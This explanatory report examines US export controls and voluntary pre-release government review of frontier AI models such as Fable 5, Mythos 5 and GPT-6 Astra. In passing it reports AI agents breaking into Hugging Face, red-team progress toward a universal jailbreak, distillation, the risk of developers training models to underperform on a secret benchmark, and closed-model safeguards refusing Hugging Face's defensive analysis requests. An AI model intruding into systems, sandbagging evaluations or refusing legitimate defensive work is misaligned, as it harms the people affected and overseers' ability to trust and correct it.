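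It is unclear whether the classifier or Anthropic's commitments persuaded Lutnick, and BIS has not published its evaluation. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. He also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. The government kept some influence after the order ended. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other American and foreign partners should get it.

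### What Kessler told Congress

The fullest official explanation came on 14 July, when Kessler, the head of BIS, defended his agency's budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), covers fines, tariffs and staffing but does not mention Anthropic. Committee members asked him about the company.

Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said that was CAISI's job. The government has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI made it before the launch, when officials let Fable 5 go ahead, or in the one day between Jassy's call and the letter.

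He also confirmed that this letter, like similar ones, had not gone through interagency review. Officials from the Treasury, the White House and the NSA had reportedly taken part in the decision informally, but no department had to give reasons, which a department must do to oppose an ordinary licence. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

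Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, since the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. A developer that hears this will probably not feel free to decline the review. Kahn (2026) had already argued in June, in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models and did not want to admit it. Kessler's answer supports that argument, at least for models that BIS considers dangerous.

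Kessler presented the restriction as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When a committee member asked whether public rules for the industry would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### Were rival models treated alike?

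Anthropic repeated Amazon's work on other models. At least eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. The US government restricted none of these. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter also said that security teams routinely got such help from other models.

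An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, officials should compare models' abilities as well as their safeguards, because equally weak safeguards pose a greater risk on a more capable model.

This is a reasonable basis for treating Fable 5 differently, provided a jailbreak could reach the abilities it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique did not reach them, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the head of the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote around the time of the launch that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards one. Both statements can be true. The British result gave officials a better reason to worry than Amazon's report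 did, although it is not known whether that result influenced them.

The official added that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That would treat equally capable models alike, but the government has not published a definition of that level or a way to measure it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also faced limits before its public launch, but the government requested them and did not send a letter threatening criminal penalties.

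In June, the House members had asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard and, if so, what the results were. On 3 August, five Democratic senators were still asking for criteria that would ensure "consistent, risk-based treatment across developers with comparable capabilities". In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they also asked what notice a company would get next time and how it could present technical evidence or appeal.

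## When does sharing an AI model count as an export?

In June 2026 Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Almost all the customers who lost access had used the models by sending requests over the internet and reading the replies, without holding a copy of either model. It is doubtful that the export regulations treat this kind of use as an export.

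*Part 734* of BIS's regulations, which sets their scope, contains the main definitions. A company exports an item when it ships or transmits it out of the United States in any manner, including by sending a file. It also makes an export when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is the deemed export described earlier. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. BIS treats the deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

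Many exports need no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an item that is not on it usually needs a licence only if BIS restricts the destination, the recipient or the intended use.

### Sending weights abroad

A company that sends unpublished weights from California to a server in Frankfurt has exported them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. When the company needs a licence is less clear.

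The control list had no entry for weights until January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule added 4E091. The E in the code stands for technology; software entries use a D. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Weights resemble object code in some ways, since machines run them and people can't read them. But because BIS listed weights as technology, a company could not use that resemblance to argue that it was free to give them to a foreign employee.

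The entry covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to JD Supra. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (its TPP of 15,800 divided by 16). A cluster of 10,000 would need about 117 days at full speed to reach the threshold, and longer in practice. The threshold was a rule that a developer could check against its own training records. But it measured the computation used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. A small model trained on the answers of a large one might acquire many of the same skills with far less computation.

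Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a licence at home, and in most other countries if they stored them in a facility that met American security standards. BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on controlled American chips. For example, a Brazilian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina.

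BIS did not restrict published model weights. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as applying to "certain advanced closed-weight AI models", and BIS stated in its data-centre guidelines that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but did not remove it until November 2026. In February 2026, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quoted a federal agenda saying that BIS still "intends to rescind portions" of the rule, and in April the provision on foreign-made weights was still in the official text. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both write as though the control was gone by the time of Lutnick's letter. It was still in the regulations,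 but it would have been little use to Lutnick because it covered only weights.

BIS kept its older controls on chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May in which BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. There is no such older control on model weights. It seems that an American company could now send the unpublished weights of its best model to an ordinary commercial customer in China without a licence, unless another entry on the list covers the model or the company knows of a forbidden user or use. BIS could stop the transfer with an "is informed" letter, but only if it learned of the plan in time.

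### Hosted access

The argument that hosted access is not an export runs as follows:

1. If the user is a foreigner inside the United States, an export requires a release of technology or source code.
2. A release happens only when the user actually learns the technology or sees the code.
3. Someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers, but never its weights, design or source code.
4. The provider is therefore supplying a service, and the export regulations generally do not cover services.

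BIS itself supplied the second step in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), where it explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal anything. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say this explicitly, but BIS thought the wording was clear enough. The State Department, which controls exports of weapons, took the same position that year, according to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC’s New Definitions of Export, Re-Export, Retransfer*.

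For the last step, BIS stated in the same 2016 rule that it does not control services as such, except for work by Americans on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons, and the servicing of an item involved in a violation. BIS has since extended its restrictions on Americans' activities to support for certain military-intelligence users. It might therefore be able to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military-intelligence agency even if no item was transferred, but that power would not extend to serving a hospital in Munich.

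The hospital is outside the United States, so BIS would not need to show a release if Anthropic had transmitted the model to it. But the model stays on the server, and only the answers cross the border. (If Anthropic runs the model in a German data centre, it has exported the weights to that data centre, though still not to the hospital.)

#### Distillation

Commerce could reply that hosted access gives away the technology because a rival can distil the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. In September 2026, the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

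Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code. BIS exempts object code from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. If BIS accepts that risk for ordinary software, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make using a model a release. The analogy is useful but not decisive, because BIS explicitly exempted object code and has never done the same for hosted models.

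A stronger objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of requests. That gives officials good reason to act against accounts that behave like a rival laboratory, but a student who asks Fable one question about chemistry has not extracted the model. Even if distillation amounts to a release, Anthropic may not be responsible for it. BIS decided in 2016 that when a hacker uses a password to take technology from a database, the hacker causes the release, and the database's owner is not responsible unless it helped.

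BIS had also dealt with this risk more narrowly in its 2025 guidelines for data centres, which required operators to limit how fast information could leave through any interface to a controlled model. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this would have applied to any interface that could send out more than about 63 kilobytes a second. The guidelines also expressly allowed operators to give customers access to models over the internet. BIS evidently saw leakage as a matter for security engineers and did not want to require a licence for every user.

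#### Single answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests another way that sharing a model could count as an export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. If a foreign user gets instructions from a model for building a controlled cyberattack tool, the instructions themselves may be technology, and the user has plainly received them.

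This theory works better than the distillation argument for the answers it covers, but it covers few answers. A recipe or a corrected spreadsheet is not technology in this sense, and neither is anything the model repeats from published sources. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers might help to develop. Users also have, at most, potential access to answers that a model has not yet written. The theory would apply equally to a weaker model that gave the same answer, so it gives no reason to single out the most capable models.

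Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, and only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.

#### The exclusion for published software

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published software, which the regulations do not cover. Software can count as published if anyone who wants a subscription can buy one, and Fable 5 was on general sale. Commerce could treat online use of Fable as an export only if it amounted to receiving the software, but in that case Anthropic had arguably published the software already.

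The defence has a weak point, however, because software counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, and subscribers could not pass on Fable. The defence would not have helped with Mythos 5 at all, because only selected partners could use that model.

### Did the June letter's legal basis match its reach?

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations, on military-intelligence users in certain countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The ECRA provision fits the letter's worldwide reach better because it is not limited to particular countries, but it applies only if officials had first identified the technology as essential to national security.

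| Who wants access | Military-intelligence concern (section 744.22) | Interim control on an emerging technology (section 4817(b)(1)) | Is there an export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese intelligence officer with an online account | Fits well | Possible, if officials had identified the technology | Doubtful |
| A hospital in Munich with an online account | Fits only if access might leak to such a user | Same | Doubtful |
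| A foreign student in Ohio with an online account | Same as for the hospital | Same | Doubtful |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights | Same as for the hospital | Same | Probably |

Both provisions let Commerce require a licence for an export, but neither expands what counts as an export. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest where it applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers.

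The Treasury has clearer authority over services under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services". But Congress barred the use of that act against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### Remote access to chips

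BIS faced a similar problem with rented computing power, and in 2026 it gradually moved away from its old advice that providing such power is a service outside the regulations. In January it made safeguards on remote access a condition of its new review policy for the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Applicants accept the conditions of a licence, so BIS did not have to claim authority over cloud services in general.

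In November it came much closer to doing so. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim in the new rule on data centres that it can regulate foreign companies that provide remote access to chips, as well as exports of the chips. BIS relied on the concept of a "transfer (in-country)", a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. When a data centre starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved.

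BIS can argue that it is still controlling chips, which are physical goods that left the United States. That argument does not cover a model on a server in Virginia, because neither the weights nor the chips have gone abroad, and a transfer of this kind can only happen in a foreign country. The November rule therefore weakens the old advice but does not settle whether Anthropic's foreign customers receive an export.

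The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating remote access. Rozenshtein describes the bill as extending export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. The bill has not become law, and BIS issued the November rule without it. A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that ECRA does not already cover remote access. BIS could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, and that a 2026 bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

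If the bill passed, BIS would still have to decide which models count as controlled technology, because it has removed its only list entry for model weights.

### Publishing the weights

An American company that emails its model's weights to a partner in Germany has made an export. The export regulations no longer apply if the company posts the same weights on a public website, where anyone, including the Chinese army, can download them. This is because the weights are then "published", which section 734.7 defines as unclassified technology or software being available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.

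When BIS revised the section in 2016, one commenter called publication on the internet a "loophole", since the website might be obscure and the material might stay up only briefly. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS confirmed the exclusion for published material anyway. It had already made an exception for some encryption software, and it later added one for files that a machine can use to make a gun. For encryption software, it also treats an upload as an export if people abroad can download the file, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. The regulations contain nothing similar for model weights. BIS could add an exception for them, but unless it does, a company can take a model out of export control by making its weights public.

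Two cases are less clear. The first is a model that anyone can download but whose licence restricts what people may do with it. If the licence limits who may pass the weights on, they may not qualify as published, although BIS does not count ordinary copyright as a restriction. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the Manhattan Institute counts permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences on 81 per cent of Chinese models and 29 per cent of American ones. The second case is a leak. BIS agreed in 2016 that its definition of "published" does not appear to address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and it left such cases to other laws.

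Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent, and its effects can spread as users build on their copies. Developers have posted more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the safeguards that satisfied officials for Fable 5 would not work for an open model, because users can remove them with further training.

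### When is an open model too dangerous to publish?

The Biden administration assessed open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication would add to the risk that already existed from closed models and other technology. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the dangers.

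The same test could give a different answer now. Britain's AI Security Institute finds, according to the Manhattan Institute, that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. An American company would add little risk by publishing a model seven months behind the frontier, because criminals could probably download an equally good Chinese model, but it would add a great deal by publishing a model as capable as Mythos 5 on the day Mythos 5 launched. If the gap stays the same, though, the marginal risk of publishing any given model falls to almost nothing within months. Because the test judges each release separately, a long series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass while the total danger kept growing.

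The Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its position in 2026 is less clear. Leicht describes officials as "flirting with restrictions on open source", but they do not appear to have announced a test for which models are safe to publish. He expects the administration to rely on informal pressure, such as stricter government purchasing rules and quiet warnings to the cloud companies that host open models.

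Officials also have security reasons to want more American open models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. In US government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model they ran on their own servers.

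The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Each model would have to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow. The faster Chinese open models improve, the closer to the frontier an American model has to be to compete, and the harder it is to judge safe.

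## How does the United States review models before release?

No federal statute requires an American company to show an AI model to the government before releasing it. But since June 2026 officials have examined several of the strongest models before launch, under a procedure that companies join voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 outlines the procedure, and the administration keeps most of the rest secret. Critics on the left and the right argue that it has become a licensing system that no law authorizes.

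### What the executive order says

Some companies were already sharing models with the government before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May 2026, the department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would also share models before deployment. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

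Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the order he signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days of testing as mandatory, but BGR's more detailed comparison and CIO Dive describe it as voluntary. The signed order also lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, whereas the draft bypassed the Secretary and named the director of NIST.

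Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the President's science adviser.
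3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government's access can begin on 2 August. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

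The order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model crosses it. If the threshold is a score on the benchmark, it could work much like the TPP threshold for chips, and a developer with access to the tests could work out whether its model crosses it. For everyone else, the outcome is as hard to predict under a secret threshold as under an open-ended test, though developers that take part can ask in advance.

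A model's cyber capabilities determine only whether it qualifies for review. The order doesn't specify what result would satisfy officials or what they may do if a model worries them. These omissions make sense if the review is truly voluntary, because officials then have no approval to grant or refuse.

In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days later Lutnick imposed his export restriction on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The restriction is legally compatible with the order, because section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments have under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those laws, ECRA. Developers therefore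 cannot rely on section 3(c) to stop the government from blocking their models. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI promised in early June to take part in the voluntary review (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. White House officials had previewed the model's abilities, and Altman discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June.

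Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview. The administration had approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

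OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and fixing security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and judged that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company cited some uncertainty about this as one reason for a phased release, but it had intended a wider launch until the government asked it to wait.

Officials were not yet following the procedure in the order, because they had not finished designing it. At a briefing on 26 June, OpenAI executives said that no voluntary framework existed, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Companies were also unsure who was in charge. Hiru News notes that the request to OpenAI came from the White House, whereas the order to Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department.

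On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 reached the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order's 30-day limit would not have prevented a longer delay, because it applies to the time before trusted partners get a model, and OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6.

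### Who chooses the first users?

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies chose their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was taking over this choice, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said companies would need explicit government approval for the partners in future rollouts.

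The same week, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had called for, to find and fix software vulnerabilities with the private sector. CNBC's source said that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. If so, the administration went beyond the order, which gives the clearinghouse no role in selecting users and describes the selection as a collaboration with the developer.

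A bank that gets a model weeks before the public has an advantage over banks left off the list, because it can find flaws in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The order says that early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing between two hospitals or two software companies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that officials could do it in secret. That is hard to deny while the criteria and the list of partners remain unpublished.

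### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the text with these and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, on 4 August, but do not plan to publish it. The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified.

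People briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the main points:

- **Coverage.** A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- **Open models.** The framework excludes them and says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are out.
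- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release.
- **Security.** During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have only limited access.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency runs the review.

This definition seems broader than the one in the order. The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, which officials are supposed to measure against a benchmark. "National security risks" could also include help designing a biological weapon, or almost any other risk that concerns officials. The classified threshold may still make the phrase more precise for the few companies that know it. But someone familiar with the August briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the key terms (Nolan, 2026, *Washington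 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

The exclusion of open models has a practical basis, since the government cannot expect Chinese developers to submit their models and cannot take back weights that are already public. Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They face fewer obstacles than their closed rivals, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In July Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely matching Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that the United States would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that the rest of the world ignored. His argument is strongest against long reviews, but taking two weeks to fix a dangerous flaw may well be worthwhile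 even if a foreign rival is only months behind.

Nolan understands the limit on employees' access to mean that the review would restrict how a company's own staff use a model. This would address a real danger, because companies use models internally before release, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model. But if companies submit models just before launch, their staff may already have used them for months.

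Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If they published it, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and hostile governments would learn which abilities the NSA fears most. These reasons do not apply to the timetable, the appeals process (if there is one) or the criteria for trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Such rules are also a problem for Congress, whose members cannot easily tell whether a company has followed rules they have not seen.

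### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In early September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the process productive. He stressed that it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

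OpenAI began a phased release on 3 September, starting with businesses so they could deal with vulnerabilities first, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports. Neither OpenAI nor the government described the phasing as a government request. OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which had stayed below the company's threshold in June, yet the government's part in Astra's launch was much less visible. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, including by isolating the model more strictly and monitoring everything it did inside the company. Officials may have found these safeguards sufficient or settled any concerns privately before the launch was announced, but outsiders cannot tell which without a published review.

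Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. It kept the model from the general public and offered it to vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access. Google vetted the first users through its Fairwind programme, which limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google planned to offer Argon to paying customers next but gave no date for a public release.

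Fairwind suggests that Google still had a large part in choosing its partners two months after CNBC reported that the government was taking over. The report could still be correct, because officials could have approved Google's list privately.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The administration also reportedly tried to control which foreign governments could test American models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates powerful models, had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of Mythos or explained why. An October report by NDTV Profit included both findings and described the policy as requiring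 White House approval before the institute could evaluate a model.

The order gives officials no power to issue such an instruction, since section 3 only provides for voluntary cooperation with developers. The administration might have relied on export controls, although it is doubtful that these cover a foreign tester who uses a model over the internet. It might also have relied on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

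There is a reasonable case for letting American officials examine models first, because if a model can break into well-protected systems, every additional organisation that has it before launch adds another place it could leak from. But the British institute is one of the few bodies with the skills to find weaknesses that American testers miss, as its work on jailbreaking Fable 5 suggested. Delaying its work could therefore leave American officials knowing less about the models they are trying to secure.

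On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

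The restored access seems to depend on this understanding between the two governments. It is unclear whether the framework mentions foreign governments. The day after Narayan's announcement, Conner still listed sharing models with them among the things the administration had not explained.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI the same day.) Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

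- controls that monitor its models during training and use, for example for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that reviews the reports from both.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under the June order, officials examine a model before release, whereas under the accord the company's own staff and an auditor it hires examine the company's controls, and no official has to see the model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the June order, towards lighter regulation. But the accord did not replace the June review, so the signatories now have both.

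On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate AI policy and deal with the companies. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. At the time of the announcement, nothing the government had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

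The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. Michael took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the leaders' warning to companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

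Michael was more specific in an interview that month, vowing to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company's refusal to cooperate might show that its model is riskier, because officials have been unable to check it, but refusal is not itself one of ECRA's grounds for export controls. An official who restricted a harmless model to punish its developer would have a weak legal case, though the developer might still prefer cooperating to contesting the restriction while its products were offline.

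On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including ones that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
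| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting that reviews compliance |

Outsiders could check most of these commitments. A reporter could easily find out, for instance, whether Meta had hired an auditor by December 31, but would have much more trouble judging the auditor's independence or the quality of the standards, which each company sets for itself.

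### Is this a licensing system in fact?

The June order does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, because they can decline the review without violating the order. Critics who call the arrangement "de facto licensing" mean that companies still act as if they needed permission.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank argues that after Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline, other developers had to interpret every request as a threat. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's models. It objects to such a power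 being used in secret, without authority from Congress or review by the courts, by an administration with a record of punishing its opponents.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime", even though he and the Center for American Progress want very different amounts of AI regulation. He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. As early as June, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

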